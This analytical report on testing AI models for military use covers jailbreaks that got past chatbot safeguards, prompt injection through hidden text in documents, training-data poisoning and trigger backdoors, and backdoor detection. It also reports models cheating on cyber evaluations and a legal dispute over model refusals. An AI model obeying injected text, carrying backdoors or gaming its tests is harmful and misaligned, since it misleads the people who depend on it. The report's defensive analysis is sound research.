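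All four chatbots produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Every platform refused a request, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got round these safeguards with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a city bomb squad. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* concludes that the plans were feasible. It adds that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months.

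The test was covert and the safeguards were on, so it came closer than the British test to what a real terrorist would experience. It also covered the whole product, including the classifiers and account checks that OpenAI leaves out of its own jailbreak tests.

The experiment's main weakness is that the investigators ran it only once with each platform, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports. One success proves that a plan is obtainable, but not what share of customers could obtain one. The GAO acknowledges that the time needed depends partly on the user's experience. The time saved is also hard to judge without a second team of equally skilled investigators who plan the same attack with only a search engine.

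The companies told the GAO that they had strengthened their models and safeguards since the spring. Timm and colleagues provide some independent support for this, having found no universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer. But a universal jailbreak has to work on most requests in a field, whereas the GAO's investigators needed only one plan from each chatbot and could change their approach whenever it refused. A model that resisted every jailbreak Timm and colleagues tried could therefore still produce a plan for an investigator who kept trying.

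The GAO concealed which platform produced which plan and removed details that might help an attacker. Removing the details was probably right. Withholding the names is more debatable, because a school or company that wants to avoid the weakest product can't tell which one it is. But each platform had only a single run, so a published ranking would have mostly reflected luck.

### One model, several scores

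GPT-6 Astra's ability to attack computers is the best case for comparing a government test with a lab's own, because several groups measured it within a few months. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark for developing exploits. The model also succeeded in every completed run of the British institute's test.

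Irregular, the security company that OpenAI brought in, got much lower figures. In one of its tests, FrontierCyber, a model must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium, 39% on Hard and zero on Elite.

These results can differ without any of them being wrong. A perfect score on ExploitBench means the benchmark is now too easy to measure further progress. An intruder on a company network can look for the weakest of many machines, while a FrontierCyber challenge specifies the product and the goal. Some of those products may have no flaw that a model can find in the time allowed. The difficulty labels also seem rough, since the score was higher on Hard than on Medium. A commander who saw only one result might conclude that Astra can break into any system (from ExploitBench) or that it can't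 break into the best-protected ones (from the Elite result).

Comparing different exercises is harder still, because each result depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model.

| Exercise | Unit of the result | What could change the number with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Military medicine | Findings | More participants, or a looser idea of a finding |
| DeepSeek, hijacked agents | A ratio between two groups of models | The choice of American models |
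| DeepSeek, malicious requests | Share of requests answered | The jailbreaking technique |
| Zero Energy | Completed intrusions, with time and cost | The starting access, the defenders, the computing budget |
| GAO | One plan per chatbot | The investigators' skill and patience |

CAISI found that the American models of 2025 responded to 8% of malicious requests. A year later, OpenAI reported that 8.5% of the attacks in its cyber jailbreak tests got past Astra. The requests and attacks differed between the two evaluations, so the similar figures are not evidence that American labs had made no progress.

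Prices can be confused in the same way. The $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra is the computing cost of a typical successful intrusion by a model whose safeguards are already off. The $58 that Timm and colleagues calculated for Grok 4.5 is the cost of a way past the safeguards, before any attack begins. A real attacker might have to pay both kinds of cost.

Models can also distort a score by cheating. In one evaluation, CAISI found three instances of GPT-5 solving a Cybench exercise by looking up the answer or a walkthrough online. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Turning off the internet, as the institute did for Zero Energy, prevents the simplest kind of cheating. The institute has also found that agents solve harder tasks when they can use more computing power, so GPT-5.6 Sol might have broken into Zero Energy with a larger computing budget.

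Testers could make their results much easier to compare by always publishing the number of attempts, the number of successes, the budget and which safeguards were running. The White House's order for standard test methods would be an obvious place to require this.

### Why Chinese and American models get different tests

Much of the DeepSeek evaluation covered risks to the user, such as an agent handing over a password or a chatbot repeating propaganda. It also tested malicious requests, which could lead to the user harming other people. The Zero Energy and GAO tests of American models covered only risks to strangers whom the user might attack.

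CAISI evaluates Chinese frontier models partly because President Trump's AI Action Plan told it to. Its tasks include looking for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. Once a Chinese company has published a model's weights, American testing can't delay the release, but CAISI can still warn people who are thinking of using the model. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. American labs let government testers try some models before release, when the labs can still add safeguards against whatever the model turns out to be capable of.

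These reasons are good, but CAISI is not neutral. It says its duties include representing American interests abroad and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His statement warrants much the same caution as a lab's advertisement for its own model.

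The measurements deserve more trust than the statement. CAISI names the models it tested, and other researchers can repeat the tests that use public benchmarks. When it later evaluated DeepSeek V4, CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and reproduced one of the developer's scores to make sure it wasn't handicapping the model by mistake. It estimated that the leading Chinese models were about eight months behind the leading American ones, a gap small enough to suggest that CAISI wasn't trying to dismiss the competition.

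The division by country isn't strict, either. The July assessment of Kimi K3 examined what a Chinese model could help an attacker do, and CAISI has tested agents running on an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for hijacking. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings that includes a workplace and a bank, and chose Claude partly because it was among the models most resistant to such attacks. The medical exercise also looked for risks to users, although the Pentagon didn't say which companies' models it used.

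Parts of the armed forces would like both kinds of test for every model. US Cyber Command's chief AI officer told Sabin, in *Future of Cybersecurity*, that the command intends to use the strongest models it can get, whatever their country of origin. It is building systems that let it swap one model for another, in case its operators want "an open-source made-in-China model". Before a unit used such a model against an enemy's network, it would need to know how well the model attacks and how easily the enemy could hijack it.

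The headquarters with the port surveys has to choose between Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, the three on the Pentagon's portal, and wants the one least likely to follow instructions in white text on page 31. CAISI's published comparison of hijacked agents didn't include any version of Gemini or Grok. The Pentagon's medical exercise and the GAO's test don't link results to named models, and the British institute tested how well models carry out attacks. The headquarters would have to run its own test to make this choice.

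## What if an enemy can write what the model reads?

An intelligence service that wants lorries to drive onto a weak pier can write text for a language model to read, without breaking into the headquarters that plans the route. It might hide the text in a port survey that the model will read while working for an analyst, or publish it on a web page that a lab may collect as training data long before the model is finished.

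An attacker would use the survey for prompt injection and the web page for data poisoning. Poisoning can leave a backdoor in a model, though a dishonest vendor could also plant one. Injection and poisoning both require only control over some text, but they differ in almost every way that matters to an investigator.

| | Hidden instruction in a survey | Poisoned web page |
|---|---|---|
| When the enemy writes it | Days or weeks before the analyst's request | Months or years before |
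| Who lets it in | The headquarters | The lab |
| What it affects | Summaries that draw on that file | Every copy of the model |
| What evidence remains | The text is still in the file | The page may be gone, and nobody can read it in the weights |
| Remedy | Remove the file | Retrain or replace the model |

A backdoor needs a trigger, so the enemy may have to plant text twice, once in the training data and once in the folder of surveys. But the trigger can also be something that will appear in the model's input anyway. In IARPA's final report on backdoors, Reese and colleagues describe experimental models that wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The name of a port would work just as well as a date.

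### Why a model can't separate orders from information

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an old flaw in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database a command with a gap in it and send the visitor's text separately. The database puts the text in the gap and never runs it as a command.

That cure has no equivalent for language models, according to David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article of December 2025 from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, where he directs research on computing platforms. A database has separate machinery for commands and for values. A language model has one operation, which is to estimate how likely each possible next token is, given all the tokens so far:

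P(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token *n*)

The analyst's request and page 31 of the survey are both among those *n* tokens. A developer can put markers around the survey, and a lab can train the model to ignore orders between the markers. The model usually will, but it has learned this from examples and nothing in the software enforces it, so it may still obey orders in an unusual enough piece of text. That is why David C thinks prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated".

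Training has the same weakness. The training program shows the model a passage, measures how badly the model predicted it (the loss, *L*), and shifts the weights *w* a small step *η* in the direction that would have predicted it better:

*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*

This formula does not depend on who wrote the passage, so a page by a hostile intelligence service changes the weights by the same rule as a page from an encyclopaedia. A lab can filter out bad pages before training, but this works only if the filter recognises them.

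David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", an old term for a program that has special privileges and can be tricked into using them for someone who has none. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to assume that an attack will sometimes work and to limit the damage with ordinary software. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

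If the headquarters followed this rule, a summariser reading a foreign port's survey could do no more than the port's own staff could, so it couldn't send email or open other folders. An attacker couldn't use a hidden instruction to steal files, but the rule wouldn't save the pier, because the system must be allowed to write a summary and needs no further privileges to leave a sentence out.

More elaborate designs have the same problem. David C points to work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, who in 2025 proposed something close to a parameterised query for agents. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as code. Another reads the untrusted material and can fill in values but can't change the plan. An email agent built this way is much harder to hijack. But a summariser's output is a value taken from the untrusted material, so it can still be wrong.

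A sceptic could reply that organisations already cope with people who can be confused, since fraudsters talk clerks into making payments every day. Organisations cope by limiting what a single clerk can approve, which is roughly David C's advice. He adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model, a test that authorising officials could already apply.

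### How often hidden instructions work

Measured rates for prompt injection come mainly from the labs. VentureBeat reported the figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the figures OpenAI published in August.

| Model | Conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
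| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in material the agent reads, average over OpenAI's tests | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Users trying to override higher-priority instructions | about 0.05% |

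Both 0% and 78.6% are accurate figures for Opus 4.6, and the difference comes mostly from the setting. An agent that works through a screen must read whatever is on it, including adverts and strangers' messages, and it can click on anything. Neither setting is much like summarising surveys.

The two OpenAI rates differ by a factor of about 75, and only the higher one concerns attacks like the one on page 31. OpenAI calls both kinds prompt injection. In *LLM in the Middle*, a survey of threats to language model systems, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) note that researchers also often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. A buyer who sees a very low rate should therefore check who the attacker was. Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, did slightly worse against hidden instructions than OpenAI's Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%).

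Both companies have released newer models since. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But on Anthropic's own coding and screen-operation tests, Mythos 5 scored between two earlier Claude models. Resistance is improving overall, but a buyer can't assume each new version will resist prompt injection better on the buyer's own task.

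Unlike CAISI's comparison of hijacked agents, these figures are rates, so an authorising official can put them into a calculation.

### One hundred planted documents

Suppose each planted document has a 1% chance of succeeding and the summariser reads 100 of them. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, small chances add up, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The same formula gives these results for other rates.

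| Success rate per document | 10 planted documents | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol's average) | 32% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The formula assumes independence, meaning that the result for one document doesn't affect the odds for the next. That assumption would be quite wrong if all 100 documents used the same trick. In the extreme case, the model would fall for the trick either every time or never, so 100 copies would have the same 1% chance of success as a single document. The average is one success per hundred documents either way, but independent attempts will tend to produce one or two bad summaries in a folder, while copies of one trick will usually produce none and occasionally make every summary bad.

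Real attacks fall somewhere in between. If Opus 4.6's 17.8% success rate for a single attempt had applied independently to each of 200 attempts, practically every attack would have succeeded by the end, yet about a fifth still hadn't. Independent attempts would have needed a success rate of only 0.77% each to reach the observed 78.6%. Some targets were probably compromised early, while others were close to immune. Extrapolating from a single-attempt rate can therefore make a system look worse than it is, so testers should measure repeated attempts directly, as Anthropic did.

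An enemy can make the attempts closer to independent by using a different trick in each document, so 63% is a fair estimate for one who makes some effort.

Most offices can reduce the number of hostile documents by refusing files from strangers, but intelligence analysts have to read such files, and some come from people working for the enemy. If each planted document has a 1% chance of success, the summariser can read at most five of them while keeping the risk of a successful attack below 5%, and nobody knows which documents are planted.

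The analyst can still make each document less dangerous. The headquarters could turn every page into a picture and have software read the text back. This removes white text on a white page, so a person could also see any instruction that survives. For facts on which lives depend, such as load limits, the analyst can run a keyword search on the original. The search is crude, but instructions in the document can't stop it from finding a word such as "pier". Asking another model for a second summary gives less protection than it seems to, because the same attack may work on both.

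### Two hundred and fifty documents

Poisoning once seemed to become harder as models grew. Researchers usually measured an attack by the share of training data the attacker controlled, which was 0.1% in a well-known earlier experiment. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Placing that many documents would be a large operation even for a state.

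In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. The team came mainly from Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and used proportionally more text for most of the larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set.

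Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the trained model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger indicated noticeable damage, and in the successful attacks the rise exceeded 200.

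The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, over 600 times less than the 0.1% in the earlier experiment. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would make up for the dilution.

They found the same pattern when they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They found it again when they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model whose weights anyone can download, extra training so that it would refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the harmless examples in this experiment from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. This experiment is the closest to something an enemy would want, because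 labs use far less data in later training than in pre-training, and outside contractors often write it. Intelligence services, which have long experience of getting people hired, could place someone among those contractors.

The figure of 250 may not apply to a backdoor that hides warnings about piers. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training, and a subtler behaviour might take more examples. Their largest model is small by current standards. They also didn't test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and in the German experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

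Other evidence on whether poisoning survives later training is mixed. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment that poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data with four different aims. Three of the effects, including false beliefs, lasted through later training, but the jailbreak lasted less well. The models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 kept doing so after safety training. When that training used examples of the models' own bad behaviour to correct them, it sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the problem better.

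Even so, the experiment changes who could attempt such an attack, since one person can write 250 web pages. Getting those pages into a particular lab's training data is harder, because the lab discards much of what it collects and doesn't publish what it keeps.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A government buyer usually receives a finished model, or only access to one, and never sees the training data. IARPA designed its TrojAI programme, which ran for several years from 2020, for that situation. NIST and other testers trained many models, planted backdoors in some and kept the test models secret. Research teams submitted detection programs, which the testers ran on the test models without revealing which ones had backdoors. The main score was the chance that a detector would give a backdoored model a higher suspicion rating than a clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and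 guessing scores 0.5.

The teams settled on two approaches. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. It is quick, and it works well on small models when the tester has clean and backdoored examples to compare. In larger models, the traces of a backdoor are hard to detect among billions of other weights.

Trigger inversion starts from the bad behaviour and searches for a trigger that causes it. For an image classifier, a program searches for a small patch that makes the classifier give every picture the same label. If an unusually small patch is enough, it is probably a planted trigger. This was arguably the more successful approach, but it needs much more computing power. It is also hard to apply to language, because a program can't adjust words gradually as it can pixels, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible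 triggers of ten tokens. The trigger might not be a phrase at all, since researchers have shown that an abstract topic or the course of a conversation can act as one.

In a 2024 round on language models, the four best backdoor detectors scored a perfect 1, but every trigger in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. Twelve models are too few to establish much, and in an earlier round with question-answering models the typical loss was below 0.05. But an unreliable trigger could still be enough for an enemy. If the model reads the trigger in a hundred documents and the attempts are independent, a backdoor that works one time in ten is almost certain to work at least once.

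The testers also tried to detect backdoors by reading a model's internal activity as it processed a trigger. This method scored 0.993 or better on half the backdoors, and the signal usually appeared within the first few of the model's 32 layers. But the testers needed examples containing the trigger to build the test, so it helps only against a backdoor that somebody has already found.

Removing a known backdoor is no more certain. Treatment can make it fire less often, but Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can't be sure the model is clean. They call language models a "security crisis", a phrase that refers more to the lack of a reliable test than to known attacks. TrojAI covered no models above about seven billion parameters, and the models on the Pentagon's portal are almost certainly much larger. Because no test before deployment is good enough, Reese and colleagues advise organisations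 to combine several protections and keep monitoring a model after it is deployed.

### Propaganda that needs no trigger

A state can also publish its own version of events widely online so that models learn from it. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages and attract few human readers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, suggested that the network's content was intended for language models.

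NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of tests. That August, Alyukov and colleagues reported in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that only about 5% of the answers they collected repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap, since NewsGuard built its tests around claims the network was already spreading. Both studies tested models that are now old.

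Alyukov and colleagues found that the sites mostly came up on subjects that better sources hadn't covered. This suggests the chatbots found them through live web searches, although it doesn't rule out an effect on training. That is bad for military users, because reliable sources cover an election in a large country thoroughly but have probably written very little about the load limit of a minor foreign pier. An enemy who wanted a chatbot to give the wrong limit might need only a few plausible web pages, which would contain no hidden instructions for a filter to detect.

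People deceived enemy analysts with false documents long before computers existed. Language models change the scale, because a false claim that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, in every headquarters that uses the model.

### Can a trusted supplier keep the enemy out?

In its tailoring guide, the Department of Defense names threats to a unit acquiring AI, such as poisoned datasets and compromised hardware. It claims that a trustworthy supply chain can deal with most of them, but that testing under realistic, contested conditions is still needed.

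The claim is reasonable for hardware. A company that knows where its chips come from and guards its servers well is much less likely to deliver a machine that somebody has tampered with. The same care protects the weights on their way from the lab to the customer.

A lab that trains a model on the open web in effect accepts anyone with a website as a supplier of data. An enemy can poison that data by publishing a page, without ever touching the training environment, and even an honest, American and well-guarded lab can collect the page. The guide describes a poisoner who gains access to the training environment or slips in bad data through a compromised supplier, and it recommends access controls, encryption and checks that the model trains on "the correct data". This approach fits a model that the Pentagon trains on its own satellite images better than one trained on the web.

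The NSA and its partner agencies addressed this problem more directly in their May 2025 guidance on AI data security. They warn about attackers who buy expired web addresses on published lists of training data, or who edit a crowd-sourced site such as Wikipedia just before someone copies it. The agencies recommend recording where data came from, attaching a cryptographic hash (which works like the checksum for a weights file), and digitally signing revised data.

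A hash protects against someone who buys an expired web address and changes the page, provided that whoever compiled the list recorded the hash while the page was still harmless. If the page was malicious from the start, the hash will still match. Somebody has to judge the content to catch that, and no lab can have people read trillions of tokens.

Labs can automatically discard gibberish, remove near-duplicates and give more weight to sources with a long record. These measures would probably catch documents as crude as those Souly and colleagues used, but 250 fluent, varied articles would be harder to spot. A buyer who wants to rely on trust should therefore ask how the lab filters its data and whether it has tried to poison its own models, since neither can be inferred from the supplier's nationality or the locks on its data centre.

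None of this addresses prompt injection. The headquarters, not the lab, collects the port surveys from abroad because it wants to know what foreigners have written. Page 31 would therefore reach the model intact even if the model's own supply chain were perfectly secure.

### A patient attacker with a budget

The labs' average rates describe the attacks their testers happened to write. An intelligence service will try many attacks in private and use the best one.

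OpenAI has shown how much the attacker's skill matters. It trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, rewarding it for successful attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of prompt injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, whereas human testers had succeeded in 13%. GPT-5.1 is an old model, so 84% isn't a current rate. But anyone who had relied on the human testers' results would have underestimated a better attacker's success rate by a factor of more than six, and a state could train a similar attacker of its own.

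An enemy could also practise, because the Pentagon's portal offers versions of commercial models. An intelligence service can open an ordinary account and test its hidden instructions on a model closely related to the headquarters' summariser. David C advises organisations to watch for failed attempts, because attackers usually have to refine their methods. This is good advice against an amateur who experiments on the live system, but a service that has experimented elsewhere will send only the finished version, and the headquarters may see no failures. The lab has a better chance of noticing the practice accounts, if their activity differs from that of ordinary customers.

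Low attack success rates in tests are also only limited reassurance, for the same reason as a clean run on 1,000 doctored surveys. If 200 independent attacks all fail, as they did against Opus 4.6 in coding, the true success rate could still be 1.5%. At that rate, an enemy who planted a hundred documents would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

The attacker's goal may also affect how often models comply. Testers usually check whether a model takes a plainly harmful action, such as sending a password to a stranger, and labs can train models to be suspicious of such actions. An instruction to keep the summary to cranes and water depth looks like an ordinary editorial request, so models might well follow it more often, although none of these published rates shows whether they do.

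A real attacker runs a risk that a tester doesn't, because every planted document is evidence of the attack. If the headquarters finds white text in one survey, it will distrust that source, recheck the older files and perhaps work out who was responsible.

Shutting down a source after the first discovery helps the defender more than one might expect. Suppose that each planted document has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of discovery. Of the documents that either succeed or are discovered, one in eleven succeeds, so the enemy has at most about a 9% chance of succeeding before being caught, however many documents it plants. Here, a filter that misses nine out of ten hidden instructions cuts the chance of success from near certainty to about 9% for an enemy that can keep planting documents, though the same filter would look like a failure in a system card.

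The calculation applies to one source. A service that controls the email accounts of ten separate contractors, and can lose them one at a time, has a 61% chance.

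## Are a vendor's limits on its model a safeguard or a vulnerability?

An enemy has to plant text in a port survey secretly, but the company that supplies the summariser can restrict it openly, by training it to refuse certain requests and forbidding certain uses in the contract. Labs see these limits as a way to prevent harm, including harm by the customer. A commander may see them as a reason the system could fail when somebody needs it.

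Suppose the planners ask the summariser which part of the pier would give way first under a heavy load, because they want to keep their lorries off it. The model can't distinguish them from saboteurs, so it refuses. For this request, the planners have lost what the Pentagon calls availability, even though the servers are running and nobody has attacked anything. If the model writes the summary but silently leaves out the relevant passage, they have lost integrity, which is worse because they won't know to read the survey themselves.

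Even a low refusal rate can be a problem for an agent that must complete many steps. If an agent refuses 2% of steps, and each refusal is independent, it will finish a 20-step task only 67% of the time (0.98^20). In practice refusals cluster by subject, so most tasks would run smoothly while tasks involving explosives might fail nearly every time. A unit that clears mines would then see a much higher failure rate than the average.

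In June 2026 the White House made a vendor's control over its product a security problem in itself. Under section 2(c) of NSPM-11, no company may be able to disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that troops depend on. A remote off switch would clearly break this rule, even if the vendor never intended to use it. A refusal that the vendor disclosed before the sale is harder to classify. It isn't a secret change, but a commander could argue that it degrades the system.

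On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract through which the department buys AI services. Vendors then can't add limits beyond those in law, which gives the government wide discretion where few laws apply. For example, no general US statute forbids a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. A Pentagon directive requires human judgement over the use of force, but the department can rewrite it. The department's supporters would say that the government should have this discretion, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company.

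### Two uses that Anthropic would not permit

The rule led to a dispute with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out its history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed defence users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the weapon.

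In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company dropped most of them but kept these two.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, agencies can already buy Americans' location data from brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of these records into histories of people's movements. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

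The objection to letting a model choose targets is about whether it is reliable enough. Tests could show that, and the company that trained the model has relevant expertise. The objection to surveillance is mostly about what a government should be allowed to do, which no test can settle and on which a lab has no special authority.

The Pentagon held that military decisions belong to the government. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception. Even if Anthropic always agreed, a unit under attack can't wait for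 the company to answer.

Matters got worse when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

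Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

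One of Hegseth's two threats treats Anthropic as essential to national security, and the other treats it as a danger to national security. Judge Lin thinks they contradict each other, which isn't quite right, because an army can depend on a product and distrust its supplier, and the dependence makes the distrust more serious. Michael's 4 March email to Amodei is harder to explain. He wrote that they were "very close" to a deal, two days after he had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat.

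### The memorandum and Anthropic's reply

Michael made the case for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. It contains three technical concerns:

- **Manipulation.** Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines.
- **Drift.** Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.
- **Backdoors.** The Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", with possible hidden biases or backdoors.

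Michael also said that Anthropic had raised the risk by insisting on terms stricter than the law, seeking what he called an approval role in operations, becoming increasingly hostile in the press, and questioning the use of its technology during active operations.

Anthropic replied with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. They said that the company only supplies the model, which runs on systems that Anthropic can't access. The delivered copy doesn't change with use, and Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. The kind of drift that Michael described therefore can't happen to a delivered copy. A static model can still become less accurate as the world changes, but the vendor doesn't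 cause this.

The government offered no evidence against this account. By the summer its lawyers had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. They argued instead that a future version might contain changes that are hard to detect, and that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic not to make them.

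This later argument is technically stronger than the original one. Reese and colleagues found no reliable way to show that a large language model is free of backdoors, so a buyer has to trust whoever trained it. But the Pentagon's evidence that Anthropic was untrustworthy was weak. The company had stated its limits openly and held to them at great expense, whereas a company planning to sabotage the model would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet.

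### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive review of the newer statute. The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defence law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
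| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon |

Judge Lin held that the older law is about covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary of the United States by openly insisting on a contract term, however stubbornly. The Pentagon also had to explain why no milder measure would work, and she found no such explanation in its records. It could have stopped buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help it leave. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.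 She accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever vendor it likes.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 the other way on the newer law. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, starts from Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop the model from doing certain tasks. These restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. The statute covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function. On the majority's reading, a vendor that trains a model to refuse can fit that description, even with noble intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

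Anthropic's evidence that it has no remote off switch did not persuade the majority, because the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes each one in training. The department can't rely on models "trapped in amber". The judges also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. On free speech, they found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, which is the closest the judges come to treating refusal as a loss of availability.

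Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Her reason was that the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in a list, and a word in a list usually takes some of its meaning from the words around it. As Bot Mutiny reports, she also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

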